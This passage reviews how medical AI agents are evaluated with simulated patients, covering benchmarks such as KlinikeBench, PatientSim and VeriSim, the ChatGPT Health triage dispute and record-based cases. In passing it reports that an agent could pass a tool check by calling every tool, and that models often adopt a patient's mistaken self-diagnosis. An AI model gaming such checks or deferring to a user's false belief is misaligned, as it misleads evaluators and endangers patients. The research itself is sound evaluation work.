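In a KlinikeBench encounter, the agent gets a short briefing, a simulated patient and typically ten tools, which are commands for looking up records, ordering tests, prescribing drugs or referring the patient. The agent has 32 turns, including tool calls, and can use at most ten of them to talk to the patient.

Fang and colleagues calculate the strict score for each task as

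*s* = *D* × *W* × *A* × *M*

where each term is 1 or 0. *D* is 1 if the diagnosis matches the answer key or an alternative the author accepted. *W* is 1 if the agent called every required tool. *A* is 1 if the details of its actions met the author's constraints, such as the right body part for a scan. *M* is 1 if the agent asked about every "must-ask" topic, which a language model judges from the transcript. A single zero fails the task.

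| Model | Correct diagnosis | Called all required tools | Must-ask topics covered, on average | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7% | 44.1% | 89.9% | 29.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | 39.3% | 88.0% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.8% | 53.8% | 76.5% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 84.4% | 8.7% | 78.3% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 29.4% | 13.8% | 87.8% | 8.1% |

The 31 models averaged 73.6% for diagnosis and 13.4% for a full pass. The separate scores are more informative than the pass rate because they show where each model failed. GPT-5.3 Codex usually found the disease but rarely did everything the case author wanted, while DeepSeek V4 Pro asked most of the right questions but still named the wrong disease.

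DeepSeek V4 Pro's result is odd because the model diagnosed 63.9% of the same cases when it got the patient's intake details in one message. Its questioning was good, so it may have had trouble with the format of the encounter, as GPT-4.1 did in AgentClinic. GPT-5.4 did 12.9 points better in the encounter than from the intake details, which contained no test results. Conversation therefore doesn't always lower accuracy, and its effect depends largely on what the written version leaves out.

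### Poor care or a missed item on a list?

Much of the 61-point gap between diagnosis and full success arises because full success means meeting every requirement in a task. A typical task has ten requirements: one diagnosis, five tools and four topics. A doctor who met each requirement 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 35% of such tasks (0.9^10). At 95% each, the doctor would pass about 60%.

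Clinicians wrote KlinikeBench's tasks and rated its conversations for realism, but Fang and colleagues do not report how any clinician scored against the answer key. Without a clinician's score for comparison, it is hard to say whether 29.4% is low.

The teacher's case shows why required steps can be worth having. The agent in the invented encounter diagnosed carbon monoxide poisoning without asking about a boiler. If the key lists heating appliances as a must-ask topic, the agent fails, and arguably it should, because the teacher might go home to the same boiler. If another author lists smoking instead, an agent that skips that question also fails, even though the answer would hardly change the diagnosis or treatment. Smoking also raises carbon monoxide in the blood, but seldom to 17%.

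The tool requirement causes most of the failures. Claude Opus 5 called all the required tools in 44.1% of tasks, so its pass rate could not be higher than that. But a tool counts as called if its name appears in the log. A general laboratory order is logged without producing a result, some look-ups return "not available", and missing vital signs come back as fixed default values. Only 132 of the 3,550 tools offered across all tasks are special studies with findings prepared for that patient. An agent that leaves out a required order therefore often misses no evidence about the disease. It may still have given worse care, since a real laboratory would have returned a result.

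The check could also reward indiscriminate tool use. An agent could satisfy this part by calling every tool it can see, though only about half are required. The formula doesn't deduct points for unnecessary tests, unlike Microsoft's SDBench, which prices tests.

Some failures come from the limit on turns. On a sample of 50 tasks, Grok 4.7 passed 22% with the default limit and 50% with a limit of 45 steps. Its diagnostic accuracy stayed at 78%, but it used all the required tools in 80% of tasks, up from 46%. Its pass rate fell to 38% with 60 steps and 30% with no limit, and chance probably explains part of that drop. The other four models that Fang and colleagues tested this way changed much less, and none of their changes was statistically clear.

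Under the must-ask rule, a fact the patient volunteers doesn't count. If the teacher says in her first reply that her partner has headaches too, a sensible doctor would move on to the boiler, but the agent still has to ask whether anyone else at home is ill. A talkative patient model can therefore make the diagnosis easier but a full pass harder. The rule has a good reason behind it, because if volunteered facts counted, an agent could get credit for them without asking anything useful.

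Some tasks also seem to be failed by every model. Fang and colleagues ran 27 model configurations on 283 of the tasks to collect examples for training, and kept only the runs that passed. No configuration passed 96 of the tasks, about a third. If each configuration tried each task once, about one run in six passed, and passes spread at random would have left only two or three tasks without one. Most models diagnose most cases, so the checklist is probably the reason for many of these failures. Either the models all miss something they should do, or the task's author required something that few people would think to do. Having a few clinicians attempt those 96 tasks would do much to show which.

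One author's preferences matter less when several experts have to agree. In *MedDialogRubrics*, Gong, Fang and colleagues (2026) had language models use medical guidelines to draft must-ask items for 5,200 synthetic patients. Three experts then voted on each item, and it stayed only if at least two wanted to keep it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of four models, covered about 52% of the items.

This suggests that the agents' omissions do not all reflect one doctor's quirks. But it is easier to vote to keep a reasonable question than to decide that every good doctor would ask it. Each patient also had about 12 items, and agents had at most 12 turns, so an agent that asked about one item at a time had no room for a follow-up.

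A full pass also doesn't guarantee that the encounter went well. A small model that Fang and colleagues trained passed a case of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm, even though some of its messages to the patient were garbled.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

A public dispute in 2026 showed how much can depend on a few cases and their labels. In January, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which answers consumers' health questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested the service on 60 cases written by clinicians. Each case had 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and sex or whether relatives played down the symptoms, giving 960 responses in total.

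The service recommended less urgent care than the answer key specified in 51.6% of emergencies. It told patients with worsening asthma or diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. It handled classic emergencies such as stroke correctly.

Each case was a single message, and the model had to choose one of four letters, from A for staying at home to D for the emergency department. It could use only the information in the message and could not ask questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the result came from this format.

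The researchers wrote 17 scenarios for their first study with the help of language models. Five models chose the right level of urgency 63.6% of the time under the exam-style rules and 70.1% when they answered natural messages in their own words. The gap was much larger for three of the models on an asthma case. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none when they had to pick a letter, but all three recommended it every time when they could write freely. Two Claude models got the case right in both formats.

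From this study alone, the team concluded that natural interaction restored the models' performance. They dropped that general claim after a second study, in which they ran the 60 original cases through six models in four formats. They kept the medical facts the same but changed the wording or the form of the answer.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Answers within the key's range | Emergencies under-triaged |
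|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the exam instructions | A letter with an explanation | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original, without the exam instructions | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | One letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

In the second study, natural messages with free answers did slightly worse than the exam format. Having to choose a letter prevented failures, whereas it had caused them in the first study. Fraile Navarro and colleagues give several reasons for the reversal. Their own scenarios differed from the original cases, and their ketoacidosis patient was much more obviously ill. The first study had also changed the general instructions along with the answer format. In the second study, much of the apparent loss arose when two language models converted free answers into letters.

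When judges converted the free-text answers for emergencies to letters, every answer that counted as under-triage got a C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The models typically told one ketoacidosis patient to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't test. The judges were instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they scored "get seen today" as a C. When the models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D every time.

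This doesn't prove that the advice was equally good in both formats, because the models produced a new answer each time and the format may have changed the advice as well as its score. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested general models, not ChatGPT Health, so their 17% isn't evidence that the product was safer than the original study found.

### Four cases and one disputed label

The original 51.6% comes from four of the 60 cases, two of asthma and two of ketoacidosis, which were the only ones with D as the single acceptable answer. Each case had 16 versions, giving 64 responses, of which 33 were too low. The two asthma cases account for 28 of those 33.

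Much therefore depends on whether D is right for asthma. In one case, the patient has taken four doses from an inhaler and can still speak in full sentences. A physician on Fraile Navarro and colleagues' team, who checked a sample of answers without seeing the judges' labels, didn't think this patient needed to go to the emergency department.

The physician disagreed with the key in other cases too. In a closer look at 15 contested answers, the physician read the model's advice the same way as at least one judge every time, but chose an urgency within the key's range in only six. The disagreement was mostly about medicine rather than what the model had meant.

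Only one doctor, a co-author, reviewed the answers, which the team had picked partly because they were difficult. The review shows that the key is open to dispute, but not that it is wrong. If D is right, all six models and ChatGPT Health make the same dangerous mistake about asthma in every format. If a same-day appointment is acceptable, most of the headline figure disappears. Asking twenty more emergency doctors would help decide which is right, but running more models wouldn't.

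Details the case author leaves out can matter as much as the label. The original study made two versions of each case, one with measurements and one without, and gave both the same label. For a patient with known type 1 diabetes, the second version left out the glucose reading, although such a patient would normally have a meter at home and could check. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that ketoacidosis without a reading is more realistic in someone who doesn't yet know they have diabetes, which would be a different case with a different answer.

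A more lenient answer key doesn't always change which model ranks first. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* scored three models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 matched the exact level of urgency in 77.3% of its answers, and in 88.7% when nearby levels that the researchers had approved in advance also counted. The other two models gained about as much, so the order stayed the same. A disputed label affects a headline figure more when the figure is based on four cases than when it is based on 150 scored answers.

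Nobody replied to the models, so this is evidence about scripts and answer keys, not simulated patients. It is still relevant to simulated patients because about 60% of the free answers made the advice depend on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient a question. A simulated patient could have supplied the glucose reading in a conversation, but only if the script's author had included one or the simulator had made one up.

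### What patients write for themselves

None of the messages in either study came from a patient. The original cases are in the first person, but they include exact durations and a count of inhaler doses, and half of them also include vital signs and laboratory values with reference ranges. Fraile Navarro and colleagues note that patients tend to describe sensations indirectly, run symptoms together and dwell on things that turn out not to matter.

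Their rewrites were meant to sound more natural while keeping every fact, but changing the tone of a case can easily change the right answer. The physician who compared the 60 rewrites with the originals rejected eight for altering the content or the urgency. Of those eight, one had added "I don't have labs", another had shifted the story to a relative, and four had softened the signs of danger.

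A representative vignette presents what someone really wrote or said when deciding whether to seek care, with no rewriting. Clinicians judge the urgency afterwards. The name comes from "representative design", the psychologist Egon Brunswik's principle that an experiment should sample its situations from the world it is meant to describe. For testing a symptom checker, which usually receives only what its users type, such a vignette is clearly better than a case written by a doctor.

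Cases built from real patient messages have weaker answer keys than expert-written ones. If a message says only "chest feels weird since yesterday, also very stressed", clinicians may reasonably disagree about how urgent it is, and nobody may ever learn what was wrong. These cases are also hard to use with simulated patients, because the message covers only the start of a conversation. If the agent asks whether the pain spreads to the arm, the simulator has to invent an answer. Adding a full medical history would solve that problem, but a clinician would then have to write most of the case.

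### Cases from real records

Medical records describe real patients, usually with a diagnosis that tests confirmed. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (*Nature*, June 2026), Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues used such records to test MIRA, an AI agent that works inside a simulated hospital record system. MIRA can question a patient, order tests, prescribe drugs and arrange surgery. The 574 emergency cases came from the MIMIC-IV database and covered eight conditions, including appendicitis, pneumonia and pancreatic cancer.

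The simulated patient answers only from the history that doctors wrote in the discharge summary. Ten physicians worked on 311 of the cases under the same conditions as MIRA. MIRA diagnosed 87.8% correctly, compared with an average of 78.1% for four board-certified physicians and 71.1% for a mixed group of six mostly junior doctors. KlinikeBench lacks this kind of human comparison.

The team's case selection makes these figures harder to interpret. They kept a case only if the main discharge diagnosis matched the emergency department's. This removed patients who fell ill in hospital or whose disease became clear only later. It also removed patients whose emergency doctors had been wrong, the group a better diagnostician could help most. Two physicians then reviewed 600 of the remaining cases and dropped 26 that lacked essential information, such as a chest scan for suspected pneumonia.

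By this rule, the doctors who first treated these patients were right every time, yet the board-certified physicians in the simulation were wrong about a fifth of the time. Some of this gap was inevitable, because a second doctor will rarely do as well on cases chosen for the first doctor's success. Working through a chat window with a patient who knows only what is in the notes probably explains some of it too. Both MIRA and the physicians did relatively badly on pneumonia and urinary infections, which suggests that some of those records didn't contain enough information to reach the official answer.

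A record also reflects what the first doctor suspected. A doctor who suspects appendicitis asks whether the pain has moved to the lower right and writes down the answer, but may never ask about a recent trip abroad. A simulated patient built from those notes can answer many questions about appendicitis but none about travel. Selecting cases in which that doctor was right strengthens this bias, because the notes then come from someone who asked the right questions. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* adapts MIRA's design and similarly limits its patient to a main complaint, a summary of the history and a list of medicines.

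Ferber and colleagues also compared the tests that MIRA and the physicians ordered with those the hospital had run. MIRA requested 51.1% of the recorded blood measurements, and the board-certified physicians requested 28.3%. If the score had required every recorded test, as KlinikeBench requires every listed tool, almost nobody would have passed. The comparison puts the physicians at a disadvantage, since the average record had 36 blood measurements and the program made them select each one separately, without the usual panels. Still, it shows that experienced doctors can get most diagnoses right while departing widely from another team's list of steps.

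### When another doctor's decision becomes the answer

General practice is a harder test of record-based answer keys because the right decision is often to refer the patient. In *GPAGENTBENCH-2K*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 2,428 cases from the records of a primary-care network. In each case, the agent must either diagnose and treat the patient or refer them to a specialist. Two senior physicians checked the cases and kept those in which the evidence supported the diagnosis or the referral was necessary.

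Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest diagnostic accuracy, 70.0%, but failed to refer 67.2% of the patients who needed a referral. Kimi K2.6 missed fewer referrals, 40.3%, but also referred 71.8% of the patients whom a family doctor could have treated. Chen and colleagues treat missed referrals as safety failures, and many probably are, but they acknowledge that referral customs differ between institutions. A family doctor far from any hospital might treat patients whom a city clinic would refer, and under the answer key this would count as an error. The physicians' review must have removed some doubtful labels, but the key still reflects one network's customs.

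Chen and colleagues did not score agents against the exact sequence of steps in the record, because there may be several reasonable ways to gather evidence for the same patient. This avoids KlinikeBench's problem with individual checklists, but it lets a correct referral after careless questioning score as well as one after a good interview.

The record still limits what an agent can find. If the agent orders a test that the original doctor didn't, the program replies that the result is unavailable. That reply is a clue, as it was in the early version of SDBench. It can also leave a sensible agent short of evidence. When Chen and colleagues made agents order tests instead of giving them the results at the start, diagnostic accuracy fell by an average of seven points. Some of that drop may come from agents choosing good tests that weren't in the file.

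DiagBench fills such gaps with generated results. Its 2,200 cases come from hospital records, published case reports and two other collections (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*). The researchers trained a separate model on hospital records to generate the result of any test an agent orders. That model is given the patient's final diagnosis, so its results carry the same risk of leaking the diagnosis as those SDBench's Gatekeeper generates.

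For 399 of the cases, physicians also wrote 3,300 scoring rules, about eight per case, and gave each a weight. An agent that misses a minor step therefore loses a few points instead of the whole case. Outside the hospital data, Qiu and colleagues' agent was only slightly more accurate than Claude 4 Sonnet (63.8% against 60.1%), but the gap was wider on the physicians' rules (50.3 against 39.1). Weighted rules keep the information that KlinikeBench's strict score loses, although someone still has to decide how much each step is worth.

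### Cases a model may have seen before

Another weakness of published cases is that the agent's model may have been trained on them, diagnosis included. If so, it might recognise the case after a few of the patient's replies and recall the diagnosis. Its score would then be weak evidence of how well it would diagnose a new patient.

Ferber and colleagues consider this unlikely for MIMIC-IV, because researchers must register before they can download it. But AI companies don't publish full lists of their training data, so the team can't rule it out and suggests treating MIRA's accuracy as a possible upper limit. The physicians had no such advantage, so any memorisation would also exaggerate MIRA's lead over them.

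The SDBench cases carry a more obvious risk of memorisation because they were published in a journal. If agents relied on memory, they should have done worse on the newest cases, which were less likely to be in their training data. They did slightly better, which is evidence against memorisation as the main explanation for their scores, although the newest cases may have been easier.

A simulated patient makes a published case harder to recognize than a written question does, because the agent starts with a sentence or two instead of the whole report. The agent can still recognize the case, though, and the transcript may not show that it did. MAI-DxO's question about hand sanitizer, for example, could have come from clever reasoning about someone who craves alcohol in a hospital full of dispensers, or from memory of the case. One way to check is to change a decisive fact so that the published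 diagnosis is no longer correct, and see whether the agent still gives it.

Newly written cases avoid the problem of models having already trained on the test, but only for a while. Fang and colleagues wrote the patients for KlinikeBench themselves, so most of the cases were probably new to the models in the first round of tests, although some drew on public case reports. They have since released all 333 tasks and 13,962 recorded attempts, which lets other researchers check the work but also means that future models can train on it.

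## How difficult or unreliable patients are simulated

Patient models are cooperative and articulate by default, but many real patients forget dates, go off topic, play down their symptoms or arrive sure of what is wrong. To simulate such patients, designers change the persona but keep the case script the same, usually by adding a few lines to the patient model's instructions. They can then run the same case with an easy patient and a difficult one and compare the agent's accuracy.

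The table applies three personas to one fact from the invented case, that the teacher's headaches clear by mid-morning at work.

| Persona | What she might say | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Overanxious | "They're so bad when I wake up, I think it's a tumour. Then by ten I'm at school and it's gone, and I just dread the next one." | When and where the headaches clear |
| Overly positive | "Honestly, it's nothing. I'm always fine once I get going." | They clear as the day goes on |
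| Forgetful | "They come and go. I was all right at some point yesterday, or was that Monday?" | They come and go |

None of these replies contradicts the script, but the forgetful teacher leaves out the best clue in the case, that she recovers when away from home. An agent that hears only her version and diagnoses migraine may have reasoned well from what it was told.

### PatientSim's 37 personas

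*PATIENTSIM* (Kyung, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient simulator with four settings. Personality can be neutral, impatient, overanxious, distrustful, overly positive or verbose. Language proficiency is basic, intermediate or advanced. Recall of medical history is high or low. Combining these three settings gives 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 personas. The fourth setting, confusion, adds one more, a dazed patient with a neutral personality, intermediate language proficiency and high recall. Kyung and colleagues did not vary this patient's other traits because confusion would be hard to tell apart from low language proficiency or low recall.

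The scripts come from 170 emergency department records covering five conditions: heart attack, pneumonia, urinary tract infection, intestinal obstruction and stroke. Two medical experts helped choose conditions that a doctor can distinguish by talking to the patient, since PatientSim offers no tests. The patient model may fill gaps in the record with plausible details, so only the facts in the record are fixed. With Llama 3.3 70B as the patient, about 39% of the sentences that carried information added something not in the record. Four clinicians rated these additions 3.91 out of 4 for plausibility.

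To see how personas affect an agent, Kyung and colleagues had GPT-4o mini interview 108 of these patients and list five possible diagnoses for each. The list included the right diagnosis for 71% of neutral patients, 59% of impatient or verbose ones, and 38% of overly positive ones, who played their symptoms down. The figure was 94% for overanxious patients, who dwell on every symptom and so give the agent a lot of information. Patients' recall made less difference (68% with good recall, 61% with poor), probably because current symptoms were often enough for a diagnosis.

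Each patient had only one persona, so the neutral and overly positive patients had different records. With around 16 to 24 patients per personality, some of the variation must come from which cases happened to be in each group.

Even PatientSim's difficult patients often describe their symptoms in useful detail. In *Think Like a Doctor*, Won, Kook and Jo (2026) therefore tell the patient model to be vague about where a symptom is, what it feels like, when it began, how long it lasts, and what makes it better or worse. They also adjusted the existing personas after interviewing physicians. Good recall now applies only to past medical history, articulate patients tend to offer their own diagnosis instead of details, and verbose patients cover missing details with irrelevant talk.

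Three physicians compared the vague and original versions of 41 dialogues, which differed only in the patient's last reply. They found the vague reply more realistic in 46.3% of cases, the original more realistic in 24.4%, and the two comparable in the rest. Agreement between the physicians was barely better than chance, so this is modest support for the change. Won and colleagues did not run the same agent with and without the vagueness, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

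### VeriSim's six kinds of noise

In VeriSim, Mansouri and colleagues divide difficult communication into six kinds of "noise": poor memory, low health literacy, strong emotion, a rambling style, reluctance to discuss embarrassing subjects, and fixed beliefs, often from reading online. Each has five levels, from none to extreme. For example, a patient at the middle level of low health literacy says "stomach" for any part of the abdomen. A patient at the second-highest level of poor memory may put events in the wrong order or merge separate episodes.

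Each of 300 simulated patients had two kinds of noise, at mild to fairly severe levels, while a verifier checked replies against the record. Seven open-weight models then interviewed the patients with and without the noise.

| Model | Correct, no noise | Correct, with noise | Change in points | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 84.5% | 69.2% | −15.3 | 34.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82.1% | 65.5% | −16.6 | 35.3% |
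| OpenBioLLM-70B | 79.2% | 63.1% | −16.1 | 36.0% |
| Meditron-70B | 78.4% | 62.8% | −15.6 | 35.2% |
| BioMistral-7B | 64.2% | 41.8% | −22.4 | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.8% | 40.2% | −21.6 | 48.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.0% | 33.5% | −24.5 | 55.1% |

The small models lost more accuracy than the large ones, even though the number of questions they asked rose by a larger proportion. The medical models Meditron, OpenBioLLM and BioMistral lost about as much accuracy as general models of the same size, so their extra medical training gave little protection. All seven models date from 2023 or 2024, so the exact losses are weak evidence about current systems.

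In VeriSim, Qwen-2.5-72B's score fell by 9.7 points with one kind of noise, 15.3 with two and 18.0 with three. Realism ratings fell to 3.71 out of 5 with three kinds, because the patient model had to fit every trait into one short reply. VeriSim instructs the patient model to stay under 50 words, which probably makes rambling patients harder than they should be. A patient who uses 40 words on a family holiday has about ten left for the cough, whereas a real rambler would keep talking. PatientSim's verbose patients, by contrast, averaged about eight sentences per reply.

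Mansouri and colleagues also sorted the failed diagnoses by cause. In 43.6% of them, the patient's tangents led the agent towards the wrong disease. In 38.2%, the agent didn't clarify an everyday phrase such as "sugar problems". In the remaining 18.2%, it settled on a diagnosis too early.

### When the patient model won't be difficult

Some language models are poor at playing unpleasant people. When Kyung and colleagues had another model rate how well eight patient models kept to their personas, Llama 3.3 70B scored 4 out of 4 as a distrustful patient, but Qwen2.5-72B scored 1.71. The researchers suspect that training models to be safe and helpful makes them less likely to sound hostile.

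The same problem affects AgentClinic's experiments with bias. Schmidgall and colleagues wrote instructions for 24 biases, some for the patient and some for the doctor. These include cognitive biases, which are errors of reasoning such as fixating on a recent diagnosis, and implicit biases, which are prejudices such as a patient distrusting a doctor because of the doctor's sexual orientation.

With GPT-4, accuracy fell from 52% to 48% when the patient had a cognitive bias and to 51.3% when the patient had an implicit bias. Mixtral's accuracy fell from 37% to 33% with biased patients and to 31% with a biased doctor. GPT-4 openly refused to follow the instruction in 25 of the 215 dialogues meant to show gender bias, and the researchers could see no bias in the implicit-bias dialogues generally. GPT-4's small losses therefore partly reflect a failure to simulate bias, rather than robustness to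 it.

After each encounter, Schmidgall and colleagues asked the patient model to rate the doctor. Simulated patients with a self-diagnosis bias rated their confidence in the doctor's assessment 4.7 points lower on a ten-point scale. Because the model had been instructed to hold that bias, the rating mostly measures how well it followed its instructions.

### Patients who push a diagnosis of their own

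A more forceful version of self-diagnosis had much larger effects. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) used 1,273 cases from the MedQA exam collection, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. GPT-4o mini picked the most misleading wrong answer and then played a patient who believed it. The patient stressed whatever supported the belief and played down the rest, but was instructed not to leave out or invent clinical facts. After three rounds of conversation, the agent chose one of the four answers.

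| Model | Correct, ordinary patient | Correct, patient with a wrong belief | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | −8.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | −7.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | −22.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | −19.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | −39.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | −25.8 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 25% of cases correctly, no better than random guessing among four options. However, 81% of its wrong answers matched the patient's mistaken belief, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. It therefore gave the patient's mistaken answer in about 61% of all cases (0.75 × 0.81). Gemini 1.5 Pro was the least affected, but 46.7% of its errors still matched the patient's belief.

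Warnings in the agent's instructions didn't help much. Telling the agent to look out for biased patients changed accuracy by −2.5 to +7.8 points, depending on the model. An instruction to consider all relevant medical aspects raised every model's accuracy, by 2.5 to 5.5 points.

Zuo and colleagues describe this setup as a stress test and say that it may overstate the effect of ordinary patients. Their simulated patients hold a firm belief from the first message to the last, and sometimes use the technical language of the exam question, such as "a bulging disc impinging on a lumbar spinal nerve". The belief also comes from the wrong answers that an exam writer designed to be tempting. A real patient who has searched online might hold a far less plausible belief, which an agent could dismiss more easily.

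### Weak agent or missing facts?

A fall in accuracy can mean that the agent handles difficult patients badly, or that the persona withheld a fact that anyone would need to make the diagnosis. VeriSim's verifier doesn't distinguish between the two, because it lets a patient hide a symptom if the persona calls for it.

Three failed encounters that Mansouri and colleagues publish, some with noise at the most extreme level, show how hard it is to assign blame.

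A simulated patient, a 21-year-old man with a new HIV infection, describes weeks of fever, night sweats, weight loss, swollen glands and mouth sores. He also has genital sores, but he is embarrassed and only hints that there is something else. The agent drops the subject and diagnoses infectious mononucleosis. His persona was set to admit such things after sympathetic questioning, so another gentle question might well have led him to mention the genital sores. Even without that information, the symptoms he described would have led many doctors to test for HIV.

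A simulated patient, a 54-year-old woman, is having a panic attack but insists that it is her heart. She has chest pain, breathlessness and sweating, and her mother had a heart attack at 60. The agent orders an electrocardiogram and blood tests to rule out a cardiac cause, while noting that anxiety could explain the symptoms. It is marked wrong, although a careful doctor would not rule out heart disease in such a patient from a conversation alone, even if she described her symptoms calmly.

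In the last case, a woman with chronic sinusitis can't remember when it started. Doctors call sinusitis chronic after about 12 weeks, so the diagnosis depends on how long she has had it. She says it has been weeks or months, "maybe longer", which is weaker evidence than the record gives but still suggests chronic sinusitis. The agent calls it acute.

When an agent misdiagnoses a difficult simulated patient, it may have misread the facts, failed to ask for them, or faced a patient who was impossible to diagnose. To check for misreading, researchers give the finished transcripts to clinicians who don't know the answer. If the clinicians can name the disease, the transcript contained the necessary facts and the agent misread them. If they can't, clinicians interview the same simulated patients themselves to see whether a diagnosis was possible. Researchers can also count how many facts from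 the script each agent obtained, because a fact that one agent obtained from a patient was available to the others.

Mansouri and colleagues came close to doing this. They asked a physician and a nurse whether a clinician could have reached the right diagnosis, but they don't report a separate score for that question. The two raters could also see the patient's true symptoms, which would make a diagnosis look easier than it was.

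Kyung and colleagues had four clinicians interview the same 108 simulated patients as GPT-4o mini. For the overly positive patients, the clinicians' lists included the right disease 69% of the time, against 38% for the model, even though the clinicians could name only three diseases and the model could name five. Most of these patients could therefore be diagnosed. Compared with neutral patients, accuracy was 14 points lower for the clinicians and 33 points lower for the model. If a competent interviewer would also lose 14 points with this persona, about 19 of the model's 33 points reflect its own weakness. This estimate is rough because 69% and 38% correspond to something like 11 and 6 of 16 patients.

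In the study of patients with wrong beliefs, another language model can take the place of the clinicians. Zuo and colleagues had o1-mini, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, give the final answer from consultations that other models had conducted, and also conduct its own.

| Who interviewed the patient | Who gave the answer | Points lost when the patient held a wrong belief |
|---|---|---|
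| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | o1-mini | 14.8 |
| o1-mini | o1-mini | 2.1 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's 39-point loss shrank by about 24 points when o1-mini, a better reader, read the same kind of transcript, so that part of the loss came mainly from how GPT-3.5 Turbo weighed the evidence. The loss shrank by about 13 more points when o1-mini also did the interviewing. Missing facts might account for the remaining two points or so, a small share, as expected when the patient's instructions forbid leaving anything out.

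A language model isn't a perfect substitute for a clinician, though. When o1-mini judged GPT-4o's consultations, the patient's belief lowered its score by 12.4 points, compared with 8.5 points when GPT-4o judged them itself. The transcripts include the interviewer's replies, so if the interviewer has started to agree with the patient, the reader sees both speakers supporting a mistaken belief.

In Won and colleagues' tests with vague patients, GPT-4.1-mini ranked the right disease first only 14% of the time, and their best system did so 27% of the time. They attribute this partly to some diseases being hard to diagnose through conversation alone. No clinician tried to diagnose the same patients, so 27% could be a poor result or close to the best anyone could do.

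### How much of the script comes out

Counting facts costs less than hiring clinicians and works with current models. In *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) test 20 recent models on several kinds of task. The health part uses 200 cases from MedDialogRubrics, each with about 27 facts that the patient may reveal. A neutral patient and five personas work from the same facts.

On average, the neutral patient revealed 63.7% of the facts, a trusting, well-informed patient who volunteers information revealed 67.6%, and a private patient who is short of time and knows little about medicine revealed 51.7%. The agents' scores for covering the expected questions followed the same pattern. On matched cases, all 20 models scored higher with the forthcoming patient than with the private one, by 7.1 points on average. Current models are therefore still sensitive to the type of patient, although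 this score measures questioning and not diagnosis.

The counts also suggest that agents missed many facts they could have obtained. Across all the patients, GPT-6 Sol obtained 37.0% of the facts and Muse Glimmer 30B obtained 71.7%. The scripts and personas were the same, so GPT-6 Sol could probably have obtained most of the facts it missed by asking for them. The private patient's instructions also require it to answer any direct question the script covers, so a low count with that persona mostly means that the agent didn't ask.

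Deng and colleagues checked how often each persona's traits showed when the conversation allowed it. They showed 81% of the time for the forthcoming patient, 34% for the private one and 18% for a private patient who also distrusted the doctor. The measured gap may therefore be smaller than it would be if the patient model played the difficult roles more convincingly.

### How common are difficult patients?

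An average score also depends on how many patients are difficult. Qwen-2.5-72B diagnosed 84.5% of VeriSim's patients correctly without noise and 69.2% with it. If 30% of a clinic's patients were as hard to interview as the noisy ones, the model's expected accuracy there would be 0.70 × 84.5 + 0.30 × 69.2, or 79.9%, a loss of 4.6 points instead of 15.3.

The designers took their settings from medical literature and the advice of clinicians. These sources help identify which traits matter, but they don't show how common each trait is among patients. None of the designers weighted their personas by how often they occur in a clinic. Kyung and colleagues assigned personas at random, so about one patient in six is overly positive. Every patient in VeriSim's noisy condition has two communication problems, and every biased patient in Zuo and colleagues' study is certain of a wrong answer. Deng and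 colleagues chose their five personas to make comparisons clear, and say that nobody has measured how common these combinations are in real populations.

Rough figures exist for some traits. Mansouri and colleagues, for example, cite a survey in which 36% of American adults had limited health literacy. If VeriSim draws its pairs of problems evenly, each of the six kinds affects a third of the simulated patients. That share is about right for health literacy but may be far off for fixed beliefs. Recordings of real consultations could supply better numbers, but researchers would need them for each kind of clinic, because people in an emergency department at night differ from those at a routine appointment.

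Knowing how common each trait is would still not be enough, because the way patients talk is related to their illness. Kyung and colleagues left out records that mentioned slurred speech or an altered mental state, so that a patient's illness wouldn't interfere with the persona settings. They then instructed some of the remaining simulated patients to act confused. In a real emergency department, confusion can be a sign of pneumonia or a stroke, and a good doctor would treat it as evidence, but in PatientSim it is unrelated to the disease and would mislead an agent that reasoned from it.

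## Whether simulated patients talk and answer like real ones

Designers based most of their personas on clinicians' advice and medical literature, so the resulting simulated patients are worth comparing with real people. Researchers judge fidelity by three standards. Script agreement means that the patient's replies match the facts in the case script. Plausibility means that a reader finds the conversation believable. Population match means that a large group of simulated patients shows the same variety and the same habits in the same proportions as a large group of real ones.

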